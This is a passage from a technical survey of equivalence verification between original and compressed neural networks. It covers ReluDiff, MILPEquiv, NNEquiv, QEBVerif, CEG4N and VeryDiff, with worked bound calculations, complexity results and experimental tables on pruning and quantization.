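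The margin must be at least 2ε everywhere in the region. On a box, f therefore never changes its choice, because the scores vary continuously and the margin would have to pass through 0. The rule thus works only where f is already robust. Near a boundary between two of f's classes, the margin is smaller than any useful ε. In their later paper on VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues found that difference bounds do not help prove Top-1 equivalence in general. They proposed δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires agreement only where f is confident.

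### What ReluDiff's limits guarantee

The rule turns the limits in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff experiments into margins. ACAS Xu picks the lowest score instead of the highest, so its margin is the gap between the two lowest scores.

| Networks | Limit ε | Typical range of scores | Margin f needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | −10 to 10 | 2 |
| HAR | 0.25 | −20 to 20 | 0.5 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.05 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
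| ACAS Xu, stricter limit | 0.01 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.02 |

The original limits for MNIST and ACAS Xu require a margin equal to a tenth of the typical range. Many clear digits probably have one that large, but ambiguous digits don't. The ACAS Xu regions are large boxes, and the margin falls to 0 wherever the advice changes inside one. A verifier could still split the box and prove agreement in the parts where the margin is at least 0.1, leaving an unproved band along each boundary where the advice changes.

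These margins assume a bound on every output, but Paulsen and colleagues bounded only the target label's score. Suppose f gives "seven" a score of 6 and "one" a score of 2 throughout a region. ReluDiff's proof guarantees that f' scores "seven" above 5, but f' could still score "one" at 7 because the proof doesn't limit that score. Proving that both networks choose the same label requires a difference bound for each output, which means ten for MNIST and five for ACAS Xu.

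The margin must be proved separately for f, and the transfer rule applies whether or not f is correct. If f classifies a seven as a one throughout the region with a margin of 2ε, f' provably misclassifies it the same way. A faithful copy also inherits any sensitivity f has to small input changes.

There is also a simpler way to check a small box, without a difference bound. If a single-network verifier proves that f classifies every input in the box as "seven", and then proves the same for f', the networks are Top-1 equivalent on that box. Since f' is the smaller network, the second proof may take less computation than bounding the difference. A difference bound is more useful when engineers have already proved many properties of f, or when the scores themselves matter.

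### From the pruned network back to the original

The smaller network is usually easier to verify, so some researchers verify it first and transfer the result to the original, rather than the other way around. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. They run part of the verification on special hardware that searches over a limited number of two-state variables, called spins, and they prune the network first to reduce the number of spins needed.

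Suppose each output of the pruned network stays within τ of the original's throughout the region. The two networks' margins for the correct class then differ by at most 2τ. If the pruned network's margin is proven never to fall below 0.8, the original's never falls below 0.8 − 2τ. With τ = 0.3, that leaves 0.2, so the original is robust as well. Likewise, if the pruned network's margin drops to −2τ or lower somewhere in the region, the original is not robust there.

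Running the same test on a set of images gives lower and upper limits on the share for which the original network is robust. If 70 of 100 images pass and another 10 provably fail, that share is between 70% and 90%.

Li and colleagues calculate τ from a formula instead of a forward pass with intervals. For each layer's weight matrix W, let ‖W‖ be the largest total of absolute weights going into any one neuron. If the outputs of the previous layer differ by at most e, and the largest value that layer produces in f is H, the next layer's outputs differ by at most

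‖W'‖ × e + ‖W' − W‖ × H

This formula is ReluDiff's rule for a weighted sum, with absolute values in place of signed ones. ReLU never increases a difference, so the formula has no term for ReLU. The calculation starts with e = 0 at the inputs and ends with τ at the outputs.

On the small network from the NeuroDiff paper, whose weights are rounded to whole numbers, the calculation has three steps:

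1. In the first layer, the largest total change in one neuron's weights is 0.2, and the inputs reach 2, so e is 0.4.
2. In the second layer, ‖W'‖ is 3, the largest total change is again 0.2, and neuron A reaches 7.6. So e becomes 3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 7.6 = 2.72.
3. The output layer subtracts one neuron from the other in both networks, so ‖W'‖ is 2 and the weights don't change. This gives τ = 5.44.

The difference therefore lies in [−5.44, 5.44]. ReluDiff proved [−3.11, 2.56], NeuroDiff proved [−1.65, 1.18], and the true range is about [−1.07, 0.62]. For a tiny network, the formula gives a reasonably good bound and is simple enough to work out by hand.

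The formula scales badly because each layer multiplies the error by ‖W'‖, which is about 31 for the layers of 1,024 neurons considered earlier. Splitting the input region doesn't help much. On a box that contains a single input, ReluDiff's forward pass gives the exact difference, but the formula is still computed as if all the errors add up. Li and colleagues tested their encodings and solvers but not this transfer.

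### Mixed-integer programming

Kleine Büning and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 proving once that a compressed network agrees with the original, then running many later checks on the compressed one. Their verifier, MILPEquiv, doesn't calculate difference bounds or pair up neurons, so f and f' can have different numbers of layers.

MILPEquiv writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's sum s lies between −2 and 2. Its output y must satisfy four inequalities, where the switch b is either 0 or 1:

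- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ 2b
- y ≤ s + 2(1 − b)

If b is 0, the first and third inequalities make y equal to 0, and the second allows this only when s is not positive. If b is 1, the second and fourth make y equal to s. Together, the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons don't need the switch b. A solver usually starts by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which allows y to rise as high as (s + 2)/2, the same sloping line that DeepPoly uses. The solver then tries b = 0 and b = 1 separately wherever it needs more precision.

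Both networks share the same input variables, and the solver searches for the input on which they disagree most. For Top-1 equivalence, it measures the gap between the highest score f' gives any class and the score f' gives to f's top class. If the largest possible gap is 0, the networks are Top-1 equivalent. The encoding requires f's best score to beat the next one by a small fixed amount, so the proof doesn't cover inputs where f's top two scores are closer than that.

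Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the method on 8 × 8-pixel images of digits, with pixel values from 0 to 16. The original network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. They made smaller versions by pruning and retraining it, and by training new networks to copy its outputs (student–teacher training).

With no restriction on the input, the solver always found an input on which the two networks disagreed within a minute. The example shown doesn't look like a digit, and the researchers consider such inputs irrelevant in practice. They therefore searched around five dense groups of training images for the largest distance from each group's centre within which the two networks always agreed. They measured distance by adding up the changes to all the pixels.

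These safe distances stayed roughly constant until half the weights had been removed, and fell sharply at 80% and 90%. At 60% and 70%, they shrank for some groups and held steady or grew for others. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest that the pruned networks concentrated on the digits that were easiest to classify.

The counterexamples were sometimes more informative than the distances. Within a distance of 13.6, less than the change from turning one white pixel black, the solver found an image that looked like a zero to the researchers. The original network classified it as 0, but the network with only 20% of its weights removed classified it as 6. Within a distance of 27.2, the solver found a digit that the original classified as 5 and the network with half its weights removed classified as 0. The researchers thought the original was wrong about this digit. Top-1 equivalence fails in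 both cases, but only the first is a reason to reject the compressed network.

On a laptop, each search for Top-1 equivalence took one to 30 minutes. For Top-2 equivalence, the solver often reached its three-hour limit and returned only a range for the safe distance. These networks have at most 48 hidden neurons, while the largest network in the ReluDiff experiments has 4,096.

### Following the on and off patterns

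Wherever no neuron switches on or off, both networks are linear and their difference is easy to bound. NNEquiv, which Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues introduced in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), therefore splits the input region along the exact surfaces where neurons switch.

NNEquiv represents the input region as a star set, which has a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far a point can move along them. It computes exactly how a weighted sum transforms this set. When a neuron is unstable on the set, NNEquiv splits the set into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. After the last layer of f, each part corresponds to one pattern of on and off neurons. NNEquiv then sends the inputs in each part through f', splitting further where necessary. On each final part, both outputs are linear formulas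 in the same variables, so NNEquiv can subtract them and find the largest difference exactly.

For the earlier pair max(0, 2.1x) and max(0, 2x), one split at 0 is enough to find the exact range. To check Top-1 equivalence, NNEquiv also splits each final part according to the class that f predicts, then compares that class with every other class in f'. With ten classes, this can take 90 comparisons for each part.

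This method has trouble with very similar networks. If compression changed the second function to max(0, 2x + 0.01), it would switch on at −0.005 instead of 0, and NNEquiv would have to process the tiny interval between those points separately. The linear solver was sometimes unreliable on such small sets, and in one case it returned very different maximum values for the same problem. Teuber and colleagues therefore use exact fractions to check that a part is empty before discarding it. They recommend ReluDiff or NeuroDiff when compression has only shortened the weights.

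Following every pattern exactly took 54,390 seconds on nine pairs of networks. The researchers reduced this to 1,553 seconds by approximating some ReLUs and splitting only when the approximation was too loose to finish the proof. The table compares this faster version with MILPEquiv under a three-hour limit per pair. The retrained copies have the same layout as the original, and the student networks are smaller.

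| Pair of networks | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1_1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 seconds | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 1_1, student | ε = 0.05 | 85 seconds | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 1_2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 seconds | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 1_2, student | ε = 0.05 | 109 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Digits, small | Top-1 | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |
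| Digits, medium | Top-1 | 95 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Digits, large | Top-1 | 13 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Digits, larger | Top-1 | 707 seconds | 386 seconds |

NNEquiv was faster on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, and MILPEquiv was faster on most of the digit networks, which have 64. The limit of 15 in the fifth row is very loose, because the transfer rule then applies to f's choice only where f's margin is at least 30. The researchers chose input regions that were difficult for NNEquiv's exact version, so the times don't show either tool's speed on typical queries.

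They also ran ReluDiff on the retrained aircraft networks. Shortening the weights to 16 bits had changed them by about 0.00009 on average, and ReluDiff proved equivalence quickly. Retraining had changed the weights by about 0.48, over 5,000 times as much. On these networks ReluDiff was slower than NNEquiv for limits of 5 and below, and could not prove a limit of 0.05. NNEquiv proved that the original and retrained networks still had nearly the same outputs, but they no longer calculated them in the same way, so comparing neurons in pairs helped little. Engineers who retrain after pruning may therefore lose much of the advantage of differential verification.

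NNEquiv was also much better than MILPEquiv at finding disagreements. In tests on 900 regions that each contained at least one, NNEquiv found an example in 890 regions within two minutes, while MILPEquiv found one in 305.

### SMT solvers

An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers. Reluplex is an SMT solver specialized for ReLU networks, but *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) used Z3, a general-purpose one. The formula encodes both networks and the condition that their outputs are not equivalent. If Z3 finds values that satisfy it, they include an input on which the networks disagree. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the networks are equivalent.

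Z3 proved identical copies equivalent in about 2.5 seconds for a digit classifier with ten hidden neurons, and in up to 26 minutes for one with two layers of 2,000. But when the researchers changed one of the small classifier's 7,960 parameters, Z3 needed 30 seconds to prove that no score moved by more than 10, and could not prove Top-1 equivalence within its ten-minute limit. With two parameters changed, it could not prove anything in that time. Z3 probably handled the identical copies by matching the two formulas, which a small change prevents.

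The same problem is almost trivial with a difference bound. Nearly all the parameters are first-layer weights, and the changes were no larger than 0.1. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so changing two of these weights moves the hidden neurons' outputs by at most 0.2 in total. A score could move by 10 only if the weights leading from those neurons were around 50.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues also compared networks with different layouts that take ten bits as input and detect three or more 1s in a row. Z3 proved one of the eight pairs Top-1 equivalent in 182 seconds. The networks in that pair had 35 and 30 hidden neurons. Z3 found disagreements in five other pairs and ran out of time on the two largest. If only inputs made of 0s and 1s matter, running both networks on all 1,024 of them would quickly show whether they are equivalent.

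In their last example, the researchers compared versions of a network that steers a car to keep it in its lane, taken after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. Z3 found in two seconds that the versions were not identical, but could not determine within ten minutes whether their outputs ever differed by 0.5 or more, on a scale from −1.04 to 1.04.

### Why some proofs take so long

All three tools usually found disagreements faster than they proved agreement, which fits complexity theory. A disagreement is easy to confirm by running both networks on the input that causes it. Problems whose positive answers are this easy to confirm are in NP, and the hardest of them are NP-complete. Proving that no disagreement exists is the opposite problem, and the hardest problems of that kind are coNP-complete.

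Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Their proof turns any question about a single network into a question about two. In the earlier example from Reluplex, the solver had to show that an output y never reaches 1.5. Let f be that network, and let f' be the same network with a few extra neurons that add this term to y:

max(0, 2 − max(0, 2.5 − y))

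The term is 1 when y is 1.5, more when y is higher, and less when y is lower. So f and f' are ε-equivalent for ε = 1 if and only if y never reaches 1.5. A fast method for checking equivalence would therefore also verify any ReLU network quickly, and that problem is already known to be NP-complete. The two networks in this proof are the same apart from the extra neurons, so a pair of networks can share most of their weights and still be hard to verify.

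The complexity of checking top-1 equivalence was unclassified until 2024, when Teuber and colleagues proved in the VeryDiff paper that this problem is coNP-complete too. Comparing only the networks' choices instead of their scores therefore doesn't make the worst case any easier. Unless P equals NP, which most researchers doubt, no complete verifier can settle every query about either property in time polynomial in the size of the networks.

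These results concern the worst case and don't predict how long a particular pair will take. ReluDiff often needed less than a second.

### The case for standard verifiers

Some researchers call ε-equivalence "approximate conformance" and prefer to check it with existing single-network verifiers. In *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (NASA Formal Methods Symposium, *NFM 2024* programme), Habeeb and Prabhakar convert the two networks into one and use a standard tool to calculate which outputs it can reach, much as Paulsen and colleagues had done with the merged network.

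Paulsen and colleagues had found merging the networks inefficient, but they tested it with ReluVal and DeepPoly, and single-network verifiers improved greatly after 2020. Merging benefits from every new improvement in these verifiers without new theory, and f and f' don't need the same layout. But it still doubles the number of neurons and doesn't use the similarity between the two networks. The VeryDiff paper acknowledges the competition from single-network verifiers, but reports that specialized tools remain faster when the two networks have similar weights.

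*Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, by Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, applies the idea to networks that control a machine, where a single difference bound can be misleading. The controller's output changes the machine's position, which determines the controller's next input. After one step, f and f' no longer receive the same input, so ε-equivalence alone doesn't limit how far apart the two machines can drift. If each step enlarges the existing gap by 10% and adds up to 0.01, the machines could be 11.6 apart after 50 steps. Habeeb and colleagues therefore define conformance between networks so that they can measure how much the whole system's behaviour changes, and they again check it on a combined network.

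## 2021–2024: integer arithmetic and removed neurons

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff assume that f and f' have layers of the same size and compute with exact real numbers. Compression for small chips often breaks both assumptions. Many such chips save energy by computing with integers, so f' has to round its intermediate values as well as its weights. Structured pruning leaves f' with fewer neurons per layer than f.

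### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Some quantized networks store only their weights in a short format, and the device converts them back to floating-point numbers before using them. This saves storage but not much arithmetic. ReluDiff can analyse such a network because f' is still an ordinary network with slightly different weights. Other quantized networks also round their activations, the values that neurons pass to the next layer. The device can then use integers for most of its arithmetic, but every neuron adds a rounding error that depends on the input.

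Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, use a tiny network to show that a bound for the first kind of quantization does not cover the second. Its inputs are two whole numbers, a from 8 to 10 and b from 5 to 7. The original divides them by 15 to get x₁ and x₂, while the quantized network divides them by 16. In f, one hidden neuron computes 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, and the output is 0.3 times the result. (A second hidden neuron outputs 0 for all these inputs.) Quantization rounds the weights to quarters, giving 1.25, −0.25 and 0.25. For a = 9 and b = 6, the results are:

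| Version | Hidden neuron | Output | Difference from f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.640 | 0.192 | – |
| Weights rounded | 0.609 | 0.152 | −0.040 |
| Weights and activations rounded | 0.500 | 0.125 | −0.067 |

Over all nine possible inputs, the largest error is 0.044 if f' rounds only its weights and 0.067 if it also rounds its activations. The two networks are therefore ε-equivalent for ε = 0.05 only in the first case.

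Rounding also breaks ReluDiff's assumption that a ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers. Rounding to the nearest quarter turns 0.37 into 0.25 and 0.38 into 0.5, so a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.25. Rounding makes exact analysis harder too. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) point out in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* that an ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces, whereas an 8-bit one has 256.

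### QEBVerif

Zhang and colleagues' tool, QEBVerif, first extends ReluDiff's forward pass to integer networks:

1. It bounds every neuron's value in f with DeepPoly and in f' with interval arithmetic.
2. It calculates the difference at the inputs, which is no longer 0. In the example, a/16 − a/15 = −a/240.
3. At each weighted sum, it applies ReluDiff's formula, then widens the result by half a rounding step in both directions.
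4. At each activation, it bounds the difference between a ReLU in f and a clipped ReLU in f'. The clipped version cannot exceed the largest number that the format can hold.
5. At the output, it applies the formula again, without the rounding allowance.

Clipping raises the number of combinations in step 4 from nine to 18. A neuron in f has three possible states, but in f' it has six: always at 0, always at the ceiling, always between them, crossing only 0, crossing only the ceiling, or crossing both.

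Zhang and colleagues work through the method on the same network with a larger input region, where a ranges from 6 to 12 and b from 3 to 9. Before the activation, the difference at the first hidden neuron lies in [−0.194, 0.133]. Without the rounding allowance of 0.125, the interval would be [−0.069, 0.008], so rounding accounts for about three-quarters of the width. The final difference bound is [−0.245, 0.118]. Running both networks on all 49 inputs gives a true difference range of [−0.152, 0.002].

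A limit of 0.2 therefore holds for this region, but the forward pass can't prove it. In such cases, QEBVerif uses mixed-integer programming, as MILPEquiv does, with extra constraints that describe the rounding. The solver looks for an input where the error is at least ε. QEBVerif can give the solver the difference bounds it found for the hidden neurons. These bounds add no new information in principle, but they let the solver rule out impossible combinations sooner.

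QEBVerif also has a version of the forward pass that keeps formulas in terms of the inputs. The table shows how many of 150 digit queries this version proved without the solver. Every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels, and ε ranged from 1 to 8. The second column shows the result of bounding the two networks separately and subtracting.

| Network | Separate bounds, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 4 bits | QEBVerif, 6 bits | QEBVerif, 8 bits |
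|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×100 | 64 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2×100 | 0 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3×100 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2×512 | 1 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4×1024 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Test accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. At 4 bits, the 4×1024 network still classified 97.71% of digits correctly, compared with 97.97% for the original. But the average difference interval was 50 wide, and QEBVerif proved only one query. The forward pass doesn't determine which of the unproved limits, if any, are false.

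Keeping formulas can prove fewer queries than using separate bounds when the rounding steps are coarse. On the smallest ACAS Xu regions, the version with formulas proved 24 of 25 queries at 8 bits, while separate bounds proved none. At 4 bits, the version with formulas proved none and separate bounds proved 15. Zhang and colleagues explain that large rounding errors build up in the formulas from layer to layer, whereas clipping keeps the plain intervals for f' within the range of the number format.

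The full method, which includes the solver, had a one-hour limit for each of 2,700 queries on networks up to 2×512. The forward pass alone proved 60.19% of them. Adding the solver raised the share of settled queries to 85.67%, and giving the solver the hidden difference bounds raised it to 88.59%, a gain of 79 queries. Like ReluDiff, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the class that f predicts, so these proofs do not establish Top-1 equivalence.

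Zhang and colleagues also compared quantization error with robustness on 30 digit images. As the input regions grew, the 8-bit network stayed robust and its error barely changed, while the 4-bit network became less robust and its error rose. They therefore suspect a link between quantization error and robustness. Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues report in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* that an earlier study of quantized networks found no simple relation between robustness and the number of bits.

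### Choosing the number of bits with an equivalence checker

QEBVerif checks a quantized network that already exists. CEG4N, which Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, introduced, uses a verifier while choosing how many bits to give each layer:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, looks for the smallest total number of bits with which f' still agrees with f on a short list of inputs.
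2. An equivalence checker tries to prove that f and f' choose the same class throughout the given input regions.
3. If the checker finds a disagreement, CEG4N adds that input to the list and returns to the first step.

A network with seven layers and between 2 and 52 bits per layer has about a trillion possible combinations of bit widths, too many to check one by one. The genetic algorithm is quick because it only runs the networks on the listed inputs, and the slow proof is done afterwards.

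CEG4N quantized five ACAS Xu networks within minutes, using between 5 and 14 bits per layer. It also found versions of two very small digit classifiers with 3 or 4 bits per layer, but only when at most ten pixels could change. When all 784 pixels could change, the checker ran out of time. In every completed run, the first candidate passed, so the experiments never tested whether counterexamples help the search.

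These proofs apply only to the input regions they cover. For one digit classifier, the checker proved that the original and quantized networks agree around ten images, one for each digit, yet quantization lowered accuracy from 91.98% to 86.7%. CEG4N adapts another method for comparison, which offers no proof of equivalence but kept accuracy at 91.29%.

The longer version of the work, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023), added NNEquiv as an alternative checker. Both versions quantize only weights and biases. The network converts them back to floating point before computing, so the proofs do not cover integer arithmetic. Matos and colleagues note that quantizing activations usually requires sample data to choose suitable ranges.

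Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen later built a system that allows f' to disagree with f. Their algorithm, CoMPAQt, handles rounded weights and activations. Across all possible inputs, it computes an upper limit on how confident f' can be when it chooses a different class from f. If f' is more confident than this limit at runtime, its answer must match f's. Otherwise, the system passes the input to a network with more bits, and if necessary to f itself. The final answer always matches f's and takes on average 3.8 times less computation than running f every time, but the device has to store several versions of the network.

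### What a proof covers on real hardware

ReluDiff's outward rounding protects the proof from errors in the verifier's arithmetic, so the reported interval contains the exact difference between the two networks as mathematical formulas. The interval does not account for rounding errors on the device that runs f'.

If the program for f always stays within r of its formula, and the program for f' within r', a proved limit of ε guarantees only that the two programs differ by less than ε + r + r'. ReluDiff calculates neither r nor r', but a standard result in numerical analysis gives a rough idea of their size. When a computer adds 1,024 products in 32-bit floating point, the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. In 16-bit floating point, the same formula gives a limit as large as that sum, which guarantees almost nothing, although actual errors are usually much smaller.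 The ReluDiff experiments shortened weights to 16 bits but treated the arithmetic as exact, so their results should hold on chips that compute at 32 bits, with only a small allowance for rounding error. A chip that computes at 16 bits would need a separate error analysis.

Integer arithmetic is easier to model exactly because integer sums have no rounding error unless they overflow, and the order of addition doesn't matter. But the verifier must round in the same way as the chip. In the small QEBVerif example, the inputs a = 9 and b = 5 bring the hidden neuron to exactly 2.5 rounding steps. The output then differs from the original's by 0.0085 if the chip rounds halves up, but by 0.071 if it rounds them to the nearest even number, which is also common. The published maximum of 0.067 is therefore correct only for chips that round halves up.

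QEBVerif's own arithmetic can also introduce errors, because the tool calculates with 32-bit floating-point numbers and its solver, Gurobi, allows tiny violations of the constraints. A result very close to ε is therefore less certain than the method's mathematical proof suggests.

### Putting a removed neuron back as a zero

Pruning whole neurons creates a different problem. If a layer has 50 neurons in f and 40 in f', ten neurons in f have no counterpart for ReluDiff to compare them with.

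The solution is to put the missing neurons back into f' with their incoming weights and biases set to 0. Each restored neuron outputs 0 for every input, so f' computes the same function as before, and every neuron in f has a counterpart in f' again. The bias has to be 0 because a neuron with incoming weights of 0 and a bias of 0.3 would always output 0.3.

If a restored neuron has value a in f, the difference at that neuron is 0 − a. If its outgoing weight in f is w, the removal changes the next sum by −wa. Its outgoing weight in the compressed network can be anything, since it only multiplies 0.

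Removing a neuron can change the output far more than rounding its weights. In the ReluDiff example, one neuron's output ranged from 0 to 9.3, and its outgoing weight was 2.1. Rounding changed the value passed along that connection by between −0.93 and 2.2, according to ReluDiff's bound. Removing the neuron would change it by between −19.53 and 0. This range is exact, so a better verifier couldn't narrow it. Other changes to the network would have to compensate for the loss.

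Researchers disagree about whether the 2020 tools could already handle pruning. Paulsen and Wang wrote in the NeuroDiff paper that their method supports both weight pruning and neuron removal by putting zeros in place of the missing parts. Li and colleagues say that ReluDiff and NeuroDiff are incompatible with the structural changes that pruning makes. They present zero-padding as their own solution in *SimCert*, which bounds the share of inputs on which two networks agree.

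The two claims are partly compatible. Before NeuroDiff can read a pruned network, someone has to identify the removed neurons and put zeros in their places, and *SimCert* automates this step. But the NeuroDiff paper already contained the idea of replacing removed neurons with zeros, and NeuroDiff's rules remain sound for the padded network. The 2020 papers did not include experiments on pruned networks, which VeryDiff's developers later carried out.

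### What retraining changes

*SimCert* uses a simpler formula for pruned networks than for quantized ones. Li and colleagues assume that pruning leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so they drop the term in ReluDiff's rule that accounts for weight changes. The only new differences then come from the removed neurons.

This assumption no longer holds after retraining. Suppose a surviving connection has a weight of 0.8 in f and 0.9 after retraining, and carries a value between 0 and 5. The change in weight can add as much as 0.5 to the difference, but the simplified formula leaves it out.

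The paper's zero-padding algorithm also copies the original weights and biases into the pruned network before the analysis, so for a retrained network f' it would bound the difference between f and the pruned network before retraining. The paper's general formula includes a term for weight changes, so it can handle retraining if the verifier uses the actual weights of f'. The bounds may still be loose, because retraining can change the weights a lot, as it did in the NNEquiv experiments.

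### Merging networks with different numbers of layers

The blocks for f and f' in a merged network can have different sizes, so zero neurons aren't needed, but both networks must have the same number of layers. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lengthens the shorter network with layers that copy each value unchanged. Such a layer has a weight of 1 from each neuron to its copy, weights of 0 everywhere else, and no bias. It can follow any hidden layer because ReLU outputs are never negative, so a second ReLU doesn't change them.

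Mo and colleagues then calculate the set of differences that the merged network can produce, splitting the set wherever a ReLU is unstable. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, as it can in NNEquiv.

If the largest difference exceeds the limit, the procedure retrains f' and checks it again. Training f' directly on f's outputs tended to cause overfitting and reduce accuracy, so the procedure moves the targets gradually. Each new target is the current output of f' plus a fraction of the largest value of f − f' in the region. If that value is 0.6 and the fraction is a third, each target is 0.2 above the current output. The procedure stops when a proof succeeds or time runs out.

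This correction is crude because it shifts the target for every training example by an amount set by the worst input. Where f' already gives a higher output than f, raising the target increases the difference. The check after each round keeps bad repairs from passing but doesn't guarantee that the process will succeed.

### Compression that changes nothing

Some neurons can be removed without changing the network's output at all. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (NeurIPS 2021), Serra, Yu and colleagues look for neurons that are stable over the whole range of valid inputs. For digit images, that range includes every possible setting of the 784 pixels.

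A neuron that is always inactive contributes nothing, so the algorithm can delete it. A neuron that is always active computes a linear formula, which other neurons may be able to replace. Suppose three always-active neurons compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 3. To remove the third, the algorithm adds its outgoing weights to those of the other two, and adds 3 times its outgoing weights to the biases of the next layer. If every neuron in a layer is stable (always active or always inactive), the algorithm can merge the whole layer into the next one.

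Proving that a neuron is stable is difficult, but showing that it is unstable takes only two inputs, one that switches it on and one that leaves it off. Serra and colleagues therefore run the training images through the network first, which quickly rules out many neurons. A mixed-integer solver then searches for inputs that put the remaining neurons into states not yet observed. When no such input exists, all the neurons not yet ruled out are stable. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was typically 183 times faster than the previous method, which solved separate problems for each neuron.

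The method removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from digit classifiers, and up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 classifiers. The share is higher for connections because each one joins two neurons and is lost if either is removed. If the method removes 20% of the neurons from each of two neighbouring layers, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the connections between them remain.

These networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes more neurons stable. Serra and colleagues chose penalties that did not reduce accuracy, but a network trained without one may shrink less.

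Exact compression shrinks a network less than ordinary compression does. Removing 40% of the connections makes a network about 1.7 times smaller, while going from 32-bit to 8-bit weights makes it four times smaller. The compressed LeNet-5 described earlier was about nine times smaller than the original. But exact compression needs no retraining, no choice of ε and no separate proof for each region. The original and compressed networks are mathematically equal, although merging neurons changes the order of the additions, so their floating-point outputs may differ in the last digits.

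## 2024–2025: VeryDiff, zonotopes and confidence thresholds

Teuber and colleagues released VeryDiff in 2024 and presented it at a conference on verification tools in 2025. Like ReluDiff, it bounds the difference between f and f' layer by layer, but it stores every bound as a zonotope, which records where each error came from. The researchers tested it on pruned networks and used it to check δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires f and f' to agree only where f is confident.

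### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of possible values with linear formulas that share variables, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Suppose two neurons have these values:

- a = 3 + 2v₁ + v₂
- b = 1 + v₁ − v₂

The sizes of the coefficients in a add up to 3, so a lies within 3 of its constant, in [0, 6]. Similarly, b lies in [−1, 3]. The possible pairs (a, b) fill a parallelogram with corners at (6, 1), (4, 3), (0, 1) and (2, −1), so a can't be 6 while b is 3. Subtracting the formulas gives a − b = 2 + v₁ + 2v₂, which has the exact range [−1, 5]. Subtracting the two ranges would give the wider range [−3, 7].

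A weighted sum of such formulas is another formula of the same kind, so applying a layer's weights and biases loses no precision. The verifier does lose precision at an unstable ReLU, where it encloses the output between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position between them. For max(0, 2x) with x in [−1, 1], the lines are x and x + 1, so the output becomes x + 0.5 + 0.5q, where q is the new variable.

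DeepPoly uses the same upper line but can place a flatter line underneath. A zonotope can't, because its two lines must be parallel. However, the zonotope uses q to represent the actual error at this neuron, so if two later neurons use the output and the network subtracts one from the other, the terms in q can cancel.

### Three zonotopes with shared variables

VeryDiff calculates one zonotope for f, one for f' and one for their difference. All three share the same input variables. The difference zonotope can also contain the error variables of f and f', plus some of its own.

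The earlier pair max(0, 2.1x) and max(0, 2x) shows why the third zonotope is necessary. Call the error variable p in f and q in f'. The outputs are:

- f: 1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525p
- f': x + 0.5 + 0.5q

Subtracting them leaves both p and q, which can't cancel, so the difference bound is [−1.1, 1.05]. VeryDiff starts from the difference before the ReLU, −0.1x, and gets −0.05x + 0.05d, where d is an error variable for the difference. This gives a bound of [−0.1, 0.1], about a tenth as wide. The true range is [−0.1, 0].

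For a connection that carries wa in f and w'a' in f', VeryDiff uses this identity:

w'a' − wa = w(a' − a) + (w' − w)a'

This is ReluDiff's rule with the two networks swapped. It uses the original weight and the compressed neuron's value, while ReluDiff uses the compressed weight and the original neuron's value.

Suppose the next layer multiplies the neuron in the example by 3 in f and by 2.8 in f'. The difference becomes

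3(−0.05x + 0.05d) − 0.2(x + 0.5 + 0.5q) = −0.1 − 0.35x + 0.15d − 0.1q

It now contains q, because the change in weight multiplies the output of f'. The bound is [−0.7, 0.5] and the true range is [−0.7, 0]. Bounding the networks separately, with only x shared, would give [−3.5, 3.15].

### The nine ReLU combinations

As before, n is a neuron's sum in f, n' is its sum in f', and Δ is n' − n. R is the formula for the neuron's output after the ReLU in f, and R' is the formula in f'. VeryDiff gives the difference between the outputs as follows. An asterisk marks the combinations that need a new error variable.

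| | f' inactive | f' active | f' unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| f inactive | 0 | n' | R' |
| f active | −n | Δ | Δ + max(0, −n') * |
| f unstable | −R | Δ − max(0, −n) * | see below * |

Six of the nine combinations need no new variable. When one neuron is inactive and the other unstable, the difference reuses an error variable already in R or R'. ReluDiff replaced the output with a plain interval in these cases.

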